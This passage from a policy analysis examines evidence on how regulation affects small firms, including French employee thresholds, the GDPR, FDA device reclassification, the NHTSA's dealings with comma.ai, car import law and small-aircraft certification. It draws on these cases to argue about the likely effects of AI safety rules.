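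They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. With flexible wages, small firms' profits rose by about 7%, because the rule reduced larger firms' demand for workers, which made labor cheaper for exempt firms. Critics of AI rules rarely consider that an exemption can leave small firms better off than they would be with no rule.

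Such a threshold may instead hold back growth. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found a sharp drop in the share of innovative firms just below 50 employees. Such firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Firms normally innovate more when their market grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

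Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rule reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from established firms innovating less, and a smaller part came from firms that never started. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold has a reason to attempt a major innovation, because a small one might leave it just above the threshold, where it would bear the cost of the new duties but earn little extra revenue.

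Later work challenged the basis of the French estimates. The peak at 49 employees appears in what employers declare on their tax forms. A brief from the French policy institute IPP, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, reports that the peak disappears entirely when researchers count employees from administrative records. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, concluded that many employers were declaring too few workers. Under-reporting carried no substantial penalty and could let employers avoid the labor law.

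If firms only pretend to stay small, the rule harms growth less than it seemed to, but it also protects fewer workers. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and judged that their results held despite it. But Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms above and below the threshold, tracked them over time, and found signs of only limited effects on performance or growth. Such limited effects are hard to reconcile with a cost of 3.4% of GDP, so the 2.3% and 5.7% figures are best read as high estimates.

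The dispute matters for AI because developers calculate their own training compute. If many models appear just under a legal threshold, some developers may have trained smaller models, and others may have counted their compute in ways that lowered the total.

### The EU's data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited how companies use personal data since 25 May 2018. Its main duties apply to companies of every size that serve the EU market, wherever they are based, and fines can reach 4% of global revenue. It is the best-studied digital regulation and a reasonable guide to what an AI law without exemptions might do.

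In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 websites, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

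Small suppliers lost business here because of their customers' choices, regardless of their own compliance costs. A website that shares data with a supplier takes on legal risk, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that large suppliers may seem safer or offer a better product. Similarly, if a law required audits of only the largest AI developers, customers might prefer audited models, and small developers would then lose sales because of their exemption.

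The increase in overall concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, and the number of suppliers per site had returned to its earlier level. But concentration in advertising, which rose by 25.3% in the first week, was still 6.3% above its starting point at the end of the year.

Three quarters of the initial drop came within two days of the deadline, so the GDPR almost certainly caused it. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites' use of outside suppliers had been growing for more than a decade, and the researchers had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Concentration may have faded because websites found ways to comply, or because they stopped expecting penalties. Serious enforcement might have made the concentration last longer.

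The effect was larger for apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of total usage, so users lost little from their exit. The drop in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the law kept out future successes along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

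The weak point is again the lack of a control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. Either the GDPR affected developers almost everywhere or something else contributed. Several facts do point to the GDPR. Disappearances jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 just as it took effect. Apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't. The number of new apps fell in Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

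The study counts apps, which large companies and hobbyists alike can abandon, so it shows that a general rule can discourage new products but not how the losses divide between small and large firms. Its estimate of users' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy. Privacy improved somewhat, as the share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though that share had already been declining.

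*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews other estimates of what the GDPR cost. Frey and Presidente estimated that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Demirer and colleagues found that companies stored 26% less data, but this raised production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data is a small part of total costs. The review calls it a robust finding that the burden fell on small firms while the resulting concentration helped large ones. The burden on small firms is plausible for a rule with so few exemptions, but the evidence that concentration lasted is limited to advertising.

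### Medical devices and approval before sale

None of these rules required companies to get permission to sell a product. US medical devices offer a test of rules that do, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, with different requirements for each. Devices in the highest class generally need approval based on clinical evidence, which costs the company $75 million on average. In the middle class, a maker typically shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and delays the product by ten months. Devices in the lowest class usually need only registration. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies.

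The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which has lighter rules. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares these types with similar ones that the FDA did not move, over the same years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the changes, and companies found the timing of the changes hard to predict, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the lighter rules.

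Twelve types of medical device moved from the FDA's highest class to the middle one. Patents and new devices more than doubled, and by some measures quadrupled. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, from a very low base of about one company per device type every ten years. Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. The smallest third of companies had the largest increase in patents.

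Many of the newcomers stayed independent. Rogers looked at 20 spinal implant makers that entered the market after a 2008 change. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought two over the next 13 years. This is the best statistical evidence for the critics' first claim because it concerns a rule that requires expensive approval before sale.

Moving a device from the middle class to the lowest had smaller effects on entry. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of the medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The estimated fall was less than half as large when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

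The safety results also depend on the class. Among devices that left the highest class, serious injuries did not change consistently, though the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations may have risen. Among those that moved to the lowest class, reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this surprising drop to product liability. FDA clearance had given makers a defense in court, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved less at small companies than at large ones, as one would expect of companies with too few assets to pay large damages. After a 2015 change in which makers had no such defense to lose, safety stayed the same.

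In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution questioned the injury data in an earlier draft of the study. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, around the time many devices moved to the lowest class. Fiedler argued that this makes earlier trends a poor guide to what would have happened without the reclassification. The 2025 version of the study adjusts for the number of procedures where data exist and gets similar results, but the adjustment doesn't replace the missing early reports. The findings on entry are more reliable because they don't depend on this database.

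Rogers also found that the effect on safety depends on how long a type of device has existed. He estimates that moving a device type out of the highest class begins to reduce the share of serious injuries when the technology is about 30 years old, and that moving it to the lowest class does so at about 63 years. The exact ages are uncertain because he fitted a straight line to a limited number of device types. The reasoning is that tests before sale are most useful while nobody knows how a product fails. That supports checking frontier models before release, since the technology is only a few years old and its failures are still being discovered. The study therefore provides evidence both that approval keeps small companies out and that removing it too early can be dangerous.

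### How closely the studies match AI rules

| Study | Comparison used | Benefits measured | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trebbi and colleagues | Firms of different sizes | None | The total cost of all rules for an existing developer |
| Becker and colleagues | Plants of different sizes | None | Running costs under one type of safety rule |
| Garicano and colleagues; Aghion and colleagues | Firms near the 50-employee threshold and firms further away | None | A size threshold |
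| Johnson and colleagues | The same websites before and after the law | Reduced data sharing, indirectly | A market-access rule that makes customers cautious |
| Janßen and colleagues | Apps before and after the law | Fewer requests for sensitive data | A market-access rule with few exemptions |
| Rogers | Similar devices whose class did not change | Serious injuries and deaths | Approval before release |

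The device study provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect, and it is the only one that compares costs with physical harm. But the FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it already considered less risky than others in their class. Fiedler doubted that the results for devices leaving the highest class would apply even to other devices in that class. The study also measures what happens when a regulator removes an approval step from an established technology, whereas AI licensing would add one to a new technology.

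The rules examined in the other studies are less like the AI laws already in force. There are thousands or millions of websites and apps, and most of their makers had to comply with the GDPR, but most AI developers fall below the revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws. These developers are more like a French firm with 30 employees, which had none of the extra duties and may have gained from its larger competitors' costs.

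Statistics will probably never settle how a law affects the developers it covers, because there are too few of them. If two of six leave the market after a law passes, no method can separate the law's effect from a failed product or a shortage of chips. There are enough small developers to study. Researchers could compare how often customers choose them before and after a law takes effect, or count how many lose access to an open-weight model they had built on.

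## Case histories of small carmakers and an open-source driving system

The statistical studies count firms and products but rarely reveal why a particular company gave up. A case history can show how a regulator's demand stopped a small firm, but not how often this happens. The famous cases are also a skewed sample, because a startup that answers a regulator's letter and carries on doesn't make the news.

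### The letter to comma.ai

George Hotz became known at 17 as the first person to unlock the iPhone for use on any wireless carrier. By 2016 he was running comma.ai, a San Francisco startup. *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017) reported that the company had 12 employees and $3.1 million in funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that now advocates for "Little Tech" on AI rules.

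The company planned to sell the comma one, a $999 box that replaced the rearview mirror. It would monitor the road with a camera and drive by sending commands over the car's electronic network. At first it would work only in certain Hondas and Acuras in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hotz compared it to Tesla's Autopilot and said the driver remained responsible at all times.

NHTSA wrote to him on 27 October 2016. Jalopnik's *Hacker GeoHotz Kills $999 Comma One Self-Driving Car Kit* (2016) quotes the letter, in which the agency "strongly" encouraged him to delay selling the device until he could ensure that it was safe. The agency saw a "high likelihood" that some drivers would use the device in ways he didn't intend, and worried that it might interfere with the car's existing safety systems.

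NHTSA sent a Special Order, a compulsory demand for information, with the letter. Tatarevic (2016) reproduced the whole list of questions in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. NHTSA asked for the installation and user instructions, the supported car models, and the planned date of sale. It asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, and what testing supported the answer. It also asked what would happen if someone plugged the device into an unsupported car. Two questions were about the mirror, which a federal standard requires. The last question was a request for any other evidence of safety.

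Hotz had until 10 November to reply to the order, and faced a fine of up to $21,000 a day only if he failed to reply. Zaleski later wrote, incorrectly, that NHTSA had threatened daily fines if the startup put untested technology on the road. According to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), the agency did warn that it could prohibit the sale of the device if it found a defect, a power it has over any car part.

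Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, thirteen days before the deadline. He complained on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats and made no attempt at dialogue, and wrote that dealing with regulators and lawyers "isn't worth it". He added that the company would explore "other products and markets", and signed off with "Hello from Shenzhen, China". The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) took this as a hint that he would look for easier markets.

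NHTSA demanded answers and urged delay, and Hotz chose to cancel. It is less clear whether a company of 12 people had a realistic alternative. Tatarevic thought an outsider could have answered the questions in a day. For example, NHTSA asked whether the company had tested the device's effect on the car's compliance with federal standards and, if not, why not, so the company could validly have replied that it had not.

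But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) notes that Hotz had to sign the answers under oath. A sworn admission that the company had done little testing would have been powerful evidence against it if it had later sold the device and someone had died. The reply cost little to write, but the testing a company would want to have done before signing it is expensive, and that expense is a fixed cost.

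Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) raised a different difficulty. Comma.ai was trying to build its system entirely from a neural network, and nobody can tell from a network's weights under what conditions it will drive safely. Tesla could have answered many of the same questions more easily because its Autopilot was not a pure machine-learning system. On this view, the burden came from the technology as much as from the company's size.

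There is little sign that NHTSA singled out comma.ai for being small. It was already investigating Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in May 2016, and in 2023 it sent Tesla a Special Order too, with fines of up to $26,315 a day for a late or incomplete response. But such fines are a much greater burden for a small company. At $21,000 a day, comma.ai would have used up its entire $3.1 million in under five months, while Tesla had revenue of about $97 billion in 2023, or $265 million a day. A flat maximum penalty acts as another fixed cost, though a firm can avoid it by answering on time.

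The mirror was a clear design fault. The Eno Center called it the device's "fatal flaw", and comma.ai could have fixed it by mounting the box elsewhere. The company's current device sits behind the mirror.

### From 73 drivers to 30,000 cars

On 30 November 2016, about a month after the cancellation, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, along with plans for a smartphone-based device that hobbyists could build. In *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, Korosec (2016) interpreted one goal as getting around regulators. Hotz himself gave commercial reasons. He wanted to give the software away to build a large network of cars sending back driving data, much as Google gives away Android to keep people on its services. He said his investors "loved" the idea.

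Use of openpilot grew slowly at first. Hotz counted 73 drivers in August 2017. The company had started selling the Panda, an $88 accessory that reads data from a car, and later went back to selling complete driving devices.

Comma.ai never left the United States. It moved from San Francisco to San Diego, where it designs and builds its hardware. Its current product, the comma four, works with more than 350 car models and costs $999, the same as the device Hotz cancelled. The company had 21 people, according to its blog post *Refactoring for Growth*, from around 2024. Hotz stepped back from daily management in 2022.

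The episode is therefore poor evidence that safety rules drive developers abroad, although the founder's farewell from Shenzhen suggested otherwise at the time. It is better evidence for the claim about small firms. After one letter, a startup dropped its only product within a day, and it took years to sell something similar again. Even so, the letter may have mattered less than the difficulty of the business. Ghost Autonomy, another startup that set out to sell a self-driving kit for ordinary cars, raised about $220 million and changed its plans more than once. It shut down in 2024 without any comparable order from NHTSA, while Comma.ai stayed in business with a small fraction of the money.

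### The safety record

NHTSA acted again on 21 September 2026 by opening a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the evaluation covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations. In five crashes, cars fitted with the devices hit vehicles that were stopped or moving slowly in their lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured another 11.

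The agency has so far confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early view is that openpilot may not have detected the other vehicles or responded to them adequately. But openpilot can be on without driving the car. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论, explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed in some models, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane and the carmaker's own cruise control handles the braking. If one of the latter fails to stop, the fault may lie with the carmaker's system rather than comma.ai's.

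Driver assistance systems in general are also known to hit stationary vehicles, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla and Ford over similar crashes. Still, NHTSA's worry in its 2016 letter that drivers would trust the product more than they should has held up fairly well ten years later. Its 2026 filing quotes the company's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and contrasts this with the fine print, which tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over.

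The limited positive evidence comes mostly from the company. Its documentation page *Safety* describes software, hardware and in-car tests before every release, a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and steering limits under which the car takes about 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to drift one meter sideways. The page also disclaims any warranty of fitness for any purpose. Consumer Reports ranked openpilot above the systems from Tesla and General Motors in 2020 for performance, ease of use and driver monitoring, but it had no crash rates to compare.

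The three deaths don't show whether openpilot makes driving safer or more dangerous. Comma.ai counts about 415 million miles driven in cars with its devices, which gives roughly 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, against a US average of about 1.2. But *Refactoring for Growth* puts the share of miles with openpilot engaged at 54%. If that share held throughout and the system was engaged in both fatal crashes, the rate for those miles is about 1.3. One more fatal crash would change either figure a good deal. Much of the driving is also probably on highways, which are safer than other roads, and NHTSA may not know of every crash.

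### Who answers for published code

In December 2016 comma.ai did not sell a product that could drive a car. Hobbyists bought the parts, built the device, loaded the free code and installed it in their own cars. The recall duty applies only to makers of cars and car parts. US law also forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but it does not forbid owners from doing so on their own cars. NHTSA would have had trouble finding anyone to send a second order to except the publisher of a free research project.

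The notice that comma.ai published with the code describes openpilot as alpha-quality software for research and "not a product". It makes users responsible for obeying local law and requires them to cover the company's legal costs if their use leads to a claim. The company's product page, *comma four*, similarly treats insurance as a matter between users and their insurers. Terms like these can shift costs from the company to its customers, but they can't bind regulators, or bystanders and passengers who never agreed to them.

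When comma.ai began selling a device to run the code, it became a maker of car equipment again. The project's page, *openpilot*, lists the comma four as the supported device. The company now reports crashes to NHTSA under a standing order that covers driver assistance systems, which is the kind of contact Hotz had said wasn't worth it. Publishing the code put the company outside the regulator's reach only while it sold no product that used the code to drive a car.

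Modified versions are harder. Anyone may alter openpilot and pass on the result, which programmers call a fork. One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026, when a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the device in the car was running FrogPilot, a fork that comma.ai doesn't maintain.

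Under comma.ai's rules, a fork must not weaken the driver monitoring or the limits on steering and braking, and a fork that changes the safety code has to pass the full set of safety tests and can't use the openpilot name. The penalty is a ban from the company's servers, which doesn't remove the software from anyone's car. If NHTSA finds a defect in openpilot, comma.ai can send an update to its own users but not to people who chose FrogPilot. It could lock its devices to run only approved software, but that would end much of what makes openpilot open.

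Developers of open-weight AI models are in a similar position, but their models are even harder to recall. Openpilot needs a physical device in the car, and nearly everyone buys it from one company with a factory in San Diego, so NHTSA can deal with that company. Someone who runs a downloaded language model needs only a computer and may never have bought anything from the developer.

### The 1988 law on imported cars

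Comma.ai's rivals had no part in its troubles, as far as anyone knows. But an incumbent did campaign for the law that put most of the grey-market importers out of business.

Until 1990, the United States let anyone import a car that didn't meet its safety standards if they posted a bond and had the car modified, normally within 120 days. In the early 1980s the dollar was so strong that a Mercedes bought in Germany, shipped over and converted could cost many thousands of dollars less than the same car from a US dealer. Hundreds of small businesses formed to find, ship and convert these cars. Americans imported more than 60,000 of them in 1985, the peak year.

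Mercedes-Benz of North America and its dealers were losing sales, and the company lobbied Congress hard for a crackdown. The importers formed a trade association to resist. The safety case for the law had some substance. Conversion shops were supposed to add items such as reinforcing beams in the doors, and regulators found that some did the work badly or falsely claimed to have done it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 1986 that the government had no assurance that the imported cars met federal standards. But the evidence was mainly about paperwork and workmanship, and it didn't establish that people in grey-market cars died more often.

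Congress passed the Imported Vehicle Safety Compliance Act in 1988, and it took effect in January 1990. Under the act, only an importer registered with NHTSA, or an individual who has a contract with such an importer, can bring in a car that does not meet federal safety standards. NHTSA must first decide that the model is eligible. Eligibility is fairly simple to establish if the maker sold a substantially similar car in the United States. If not, the importer has to show that the model can be made to comply, which may mean buying several cars and crashing them. The registered importer also takes on the manufacturer's duty to recall and repair defective cars. Cars at least 25 years old are exempt.

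These duties combine licensing of the importer with licensing of each model. They cost Mercedes-Benz nothing, because it already certified the cars it sold through its dealers. This is close to a pure case of raising rivals' costs and of Yandle's coalition of moral and commercial interests.

By the mid-1990s, imports of this kind were down to a few hundred cars a year. The law was not the only cause. The dollar lost about half its value against the German mark between early 1985 and the end of 1987, which wiped out most of the savings from importing before Congress voted. The Environmental Protection Agency also tightened its import rules in 1988 and ended an exemption for older cars. Many of the small importers would have closed even without the law. Its more lasting effect was to stop them from coming back when exchange rates next made importing attractive.

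Some small firms did register and stay in business. J.K. Technologies of Baltimore was among the first, in 1990, and was still petitioning NHTSA to admit new models decades later. Registered importers also found a large new business in cars built for Canada, which are nearly identical to US models and cheap to convert. The firms that specialized in unusual cars did worse. Motorex, a California company, paid for crash tests of the Nissan Skyline, a Japanese sports car with no US equivalent, and NHTSA declared the model eligible around 2000. Motorex then delivered some cars without the required changes, and it collapsed a few years later. The case shows that the rules made a small firm pay for crash tests before it could sell any cars, but also that regulators had good reason to check the firm's work.

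### Exemptions for small carmakers

Congress has also tried to protect small carmakers from the cost of safety standards. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption from particular standards, and in 2015 Congress added a separate route for replicas of old cars.

| Route | Who qualifies | Limits | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Makers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the past year and tried in good faith to comply | Up to three years, renewable | Every standard not named in the exemption, and recalls |
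| Safety innovation, low emissions or equivalent overall safety | Makers of any size | 2,500 exempt vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months; up to two years, renewable | The same |
| Replica vehicles | Makers that build no more than 5,000 vehicles a year | 325 replicas a year of cars at least 25 years old | Standards for parts such as tires and seat belts, emissions rules, and recalls |

Tesla used the hardship route for its first car, the Roadster. In January 2008, NHTSA exempted the car for three years from its rules on advanced air bags, which adjust to protect children and small adults. The Roadster still had ordinary air bags. Tesla sold about 2,450 Roadsters worldwide and designed its next car, the Model S, to meet the standards. Lotus had a similar exemption for the Elise, the car on which the Roadster was based. When that exemption expired in 2011, Lotus stopped selling the road-going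 Elise in the United States. A temporary exemption can help a company that is growing toward compliance, but it only postpones the cost for a company that intends to stay small.

A hardship exemption is also not automatic. The company must disclose its finances to NHTSA, explain what it has done to comply and what compliance would cost, and wait while the agency publishes the application and takes public comments. Applying is itself a fixed compliance cost, and the company can't sell the car until NHTSA grants the exemption.

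The replica law shows that an exemption can help nobody until regulators write the rules for it. Congress passed the law in December 2015 and gave the Department of Transportation a year to write the rules. In January 2016, a Texas company that owns the DeLorean name announced that it would build new versions of the 1980s sports car, then waited for the rules. The trade association for specialty car parts, which had campaigned for the law, sued the department over the delay in 2019. NHTSA issued the final rule in March 2022, more than five years late. The English sports car maker Morgan has since used the law to sell its Plus Four in the United States, where it had not sold a new four-wheeled car for nearly two decades.

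Revenue thresholds in AI laws such as California's avoid this problem because a developer below the threshold doesn't have to apply to anyone or wait for an agency to write a rule.

Nobody can measure whether the exempt cars are more dangerous, because there are so few of them. If a company sold 325 replicas in its first year and each was driven 3,000 miles a year, together they would cover about a million miles a year. At the average US death rate, there would be roughly one death every 80 years. Even if replicas were five times as deadly as other cars, there would be about one every 16 years.

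That small total is the real safety argument for the exemption, because a cap on the number of cars limits both the harm they can do and the burden on the maker. A limit on a software developer's revenue or staff doesn't limit harm in this way. Openpilot went from 73 drivers to about 30,000 cars at a company that still had only 21 employees around 2024, even though it needed a factory to get there. An open-weight model can reach far more users while its developer earns nothing from them.

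## What happened when aviation rules were eased for small makers

So few people drive replica cars that nobody can tell whether lighter rules made them more dangerous. Small aircraft are a better test. Since 2004 the FAA has relaxed its rules for small-aircraft makers three times, and for much longer it has let amateurs build and fly their own aircraft without an approved design.

### Certification, lawsuits and the collapse in production

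Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations sets the standards a small airplane must meet to get a type certificate. Estimates of what certification used to cost vary widely. A column in General Aviation News (2012) used $25 million as a round number. A month later, industry officials in General Aviation News (2012) put the figure at $500,000 to $1 million. Flying's *Part 23* estimated about $100 million and seven to ten years for a startup with a new four-seater. The lowest figure probably covers only tests and paperwork, while the highest probably includes designing the airplane and paying the staff for up to a decade.

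Part 23 also became stricter for simple airplanes. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that as companies built faster and more complex light airplanes, the agency added stricter standards, often based on those for airliners. Because the agency sorted airplanes by weight and engine type, some of those standards applied to simple designs too.

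US makers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft outside the airlines) in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The cost of approving new designs can't explain most of that fall. Cessna decided in the mid-1980s to stop making piston airplanes, although it already held type certificates (design approvals) for them.

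The industry blamed lawsuits for the collapse in sales. GAO reports that claims and legal defense cost US makers $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine piston airplanes said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per airplane built. But the collapse explains part of that figure. Most claims concerned aircraft already in use, so as sales fell, makers had to spread the expense over fewer new airplanes. Divided among 18,000 aircraft, the $210 million would have come to less than $12,000 each.

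In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft and parts more than 18 years after delivery. The law is a useful test because it reduced liability just as the FAA was making certification harder. The agency made about 800 changes to Part 23 between 1994 and 1996, which raised the cost of certifying a simple airplane.

Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and Cessna went back to making piston airplanes. The strong economy of the late 1990s and a new system that let companies buy shares in a business jet also helped increase shipments. One large maker's open lawsuits fell from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. But the industry had recovered only about a ninth of the sales it had lost since 1978, and prices kept rising faster than inflation. Cessna alone had promised more than 2,000 piston airplanes a year, according to Aviation Consumer, but it shipped about 3,000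 in its first four years or so back in production.

Liability was therefore one cause among several. The experts GAO consulted also mentioned recessions, fuel prices and competition from used airplanes, which can fly for 30 years or more. By 2018 annual US production of piston aircraft had fallen to 1,139, as AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance* reports, and a new single-engine airplane cost more than $500,000.

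The episode is relevant to David Sacks's preference for lawsuits over an approval process. Lawsuits were hardest on old companies with thousands of aging airplanes in use. A startup has no 18-year-old airplanes, so the 1994 law gave it little immediate help. Approval is harder on newcomers, because its cost is largely fixed and they have few sales to spread it over at first.

Even so, two newcomers, Cirrus and Lancair, won approval for four-seat airplanes under the old Part 23 in 1998. Both had started by selling kits to amateur builders, which let them earn money and test ideas before seeking certification. Cessna bought Lancair's certified airplane business, by then renamed Columbia, after it went bankrupt in 2007, and a Chinese state-owned company bought Cirrus in 2011.

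### Aircraft built at home

An amateur-built aircraft needs no type certificate. The FAA requires amateurs to do most of the construction for their own education or recreation, which pilots call the 51% rule. An inspector examines the finished aircraft and issues an experimental certificate. The owner then usually has to fly it for 25 to 40 hours in an assigned area, without passengers, to show it is safe. After that, the owner can take friends along but can't carry paying passengers.

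A company can sell kits for these aircraft without FAA approval of the design, as long as the kit leaves enough work to the buyer. Many small companies have done so. Customers of Van's Aircraft, an Oregon firm, have finished more than 11,000 airplanes. GAO found that from 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine aircraft built from kits than built by traditional manufacturers.

Amateur-built aircraft have a worse safety record than other general aviation aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate, studied them in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). They made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet in 2011 but had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. An amateur-built aircraft was therefore about 2.4 times as likely as another general aviation aircraft to have a fatal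 accident that year. General aviation had roughly 270 fatal accidents in 2011, so amateur-built aircraft had about 33 more than they would have had at the rest of the fleet's rate.

That comparison is rough. It makes amateur-built aircraft look worse than a comparison with similar factory-built airplanes would, because the rest of the fleet includes corporate jets, which professional pilots fly about as safely as airliners. But amateur-built aircraft probably fly fewer hours a year than the rest, so the gap per hour may be wider. Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* notes that the 2011 figures matched those for the previous decade.

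The timing of the accidents is more informative. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents the builders, summarized the study's findings in *Experimental-Amateur Built Aircraft Safety* (2013). Accidents tended to happen early in an aircraft's life and during a new owner's first hours flying an aircraft someone else had built. Engine failure and loss of control were the most common causes. The accidents early in an aircraft's life support the rule that keeps passengers out during test flights. Those involving new owners point to a weakness in the exemption. Letting people take risks with a machine they built and understand makes sense, but someone who buys a used one lacks that knowledge.

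Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft fell by 30% in the 2013 fiscal year, according to AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* (2013). The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) credited safety campaigns, but with only a few dozen fatal accidents a year, a one-year drop could easily be due to chance.

### Light-sport aircraft

In 2004 the FAA created a category of finished aircraft that companies could sell without a type certificate. The maker declares that each aircraft meets standards written by committees of ASTM International, a private organization in which manufacturers, regulators and other experts vote on technical requirements. The FAA decides whether to accept the standards but doesn't approve each design. US carmakers self-certify in much the same way.

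In return, the FAA limited the airplanes to two seats, a top speed of 120 knots and, in most cases, a weight of 1,320 pounds. The agency deliberately set requirements stricter than those for amateur-built aircraft and looser than those in Part 23, according to its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023).

Companies brought out 126 new light-sport models in the first seven years, but very few new designs under Part 23. The September 2012 column in General Aviation News put the cost of certifying a light-sport aircraft at around $150,000, compared with $25 million under Part 23. Both were rough numbers offered for discussion, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap.

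Many of the new models came from European companies that already built similar aircraft, so easing the rules drew foreign makers into the US market. Cessna entered with the two-seat Skycatcher, built in China to save money, but despite its size it gave up after a few years.

Self-certification had problems. When FAA teams assessed light-sport makers in 2008 and 2009, they found that many could not fully document that their aircraft met the standards they had declared. In April 2009 the NTSB urged the FAA to ground the Zodiac CH-601XL, a two-seater sold both as a kit and as a finished light-sport aircraft. Six had broken up in flight since 2006, killing ten people. Investigators suspected flutter, a vibration that can tear off a wing, and the NTSB asked ASTM to strengthen its light-sport standard. Because the standard was too weak, a maker could have followed it and still sold a dangerous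 airplane.

The overall record is better than that case suggests. The FAA found that light-sport aircraft had a lower accident rate than amateur-built airplanes, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Long-Awaited Rulemaking Proposal for MOSAIC*. Aviation Safety's *Is MOSAIC In Your Future?* quotes the agency's finding that their fatal accident rates since 2011 were between those of experimental and conventionally certified aircraft, as the agency had intended. Meredith Holladay objected in a comment to the FAA that the data were limited and skewed to support further easing.

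Those rates also don't isolate the effect of the lighter design rules. Light-sport pilots can qualify with about half the usual minimum training and without an FAA medical certificate, which might raise the rate, but they had to fly in daylight and good weather, which might lower it.

### The rewrite of Part 23

The second easing kept FAA approval but changed the standards. An official committee had set out to halve the cost of certification and double safety. The new Part 23, which took effect in August 2017, replaced detailed design requirements with goals. For example, the FAA reduced 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment to one, which requires in general terms that markings be conspicuous and make an instrument's function clear. To meet each goal, a maker can use an ASTM standard, propose its own method or follow the old rules, but it needs the FAA to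 accept its choice.

The FAA's forecast was much more modest than the committee's target. The agency expected total cost savings of $9.9 million, less than half the $25 million that General Aviation News had used as the cost of certifying a single airplane. It also expected $17.9 million in safety benefits from new requirements to help prevent stalls and other losses of control.

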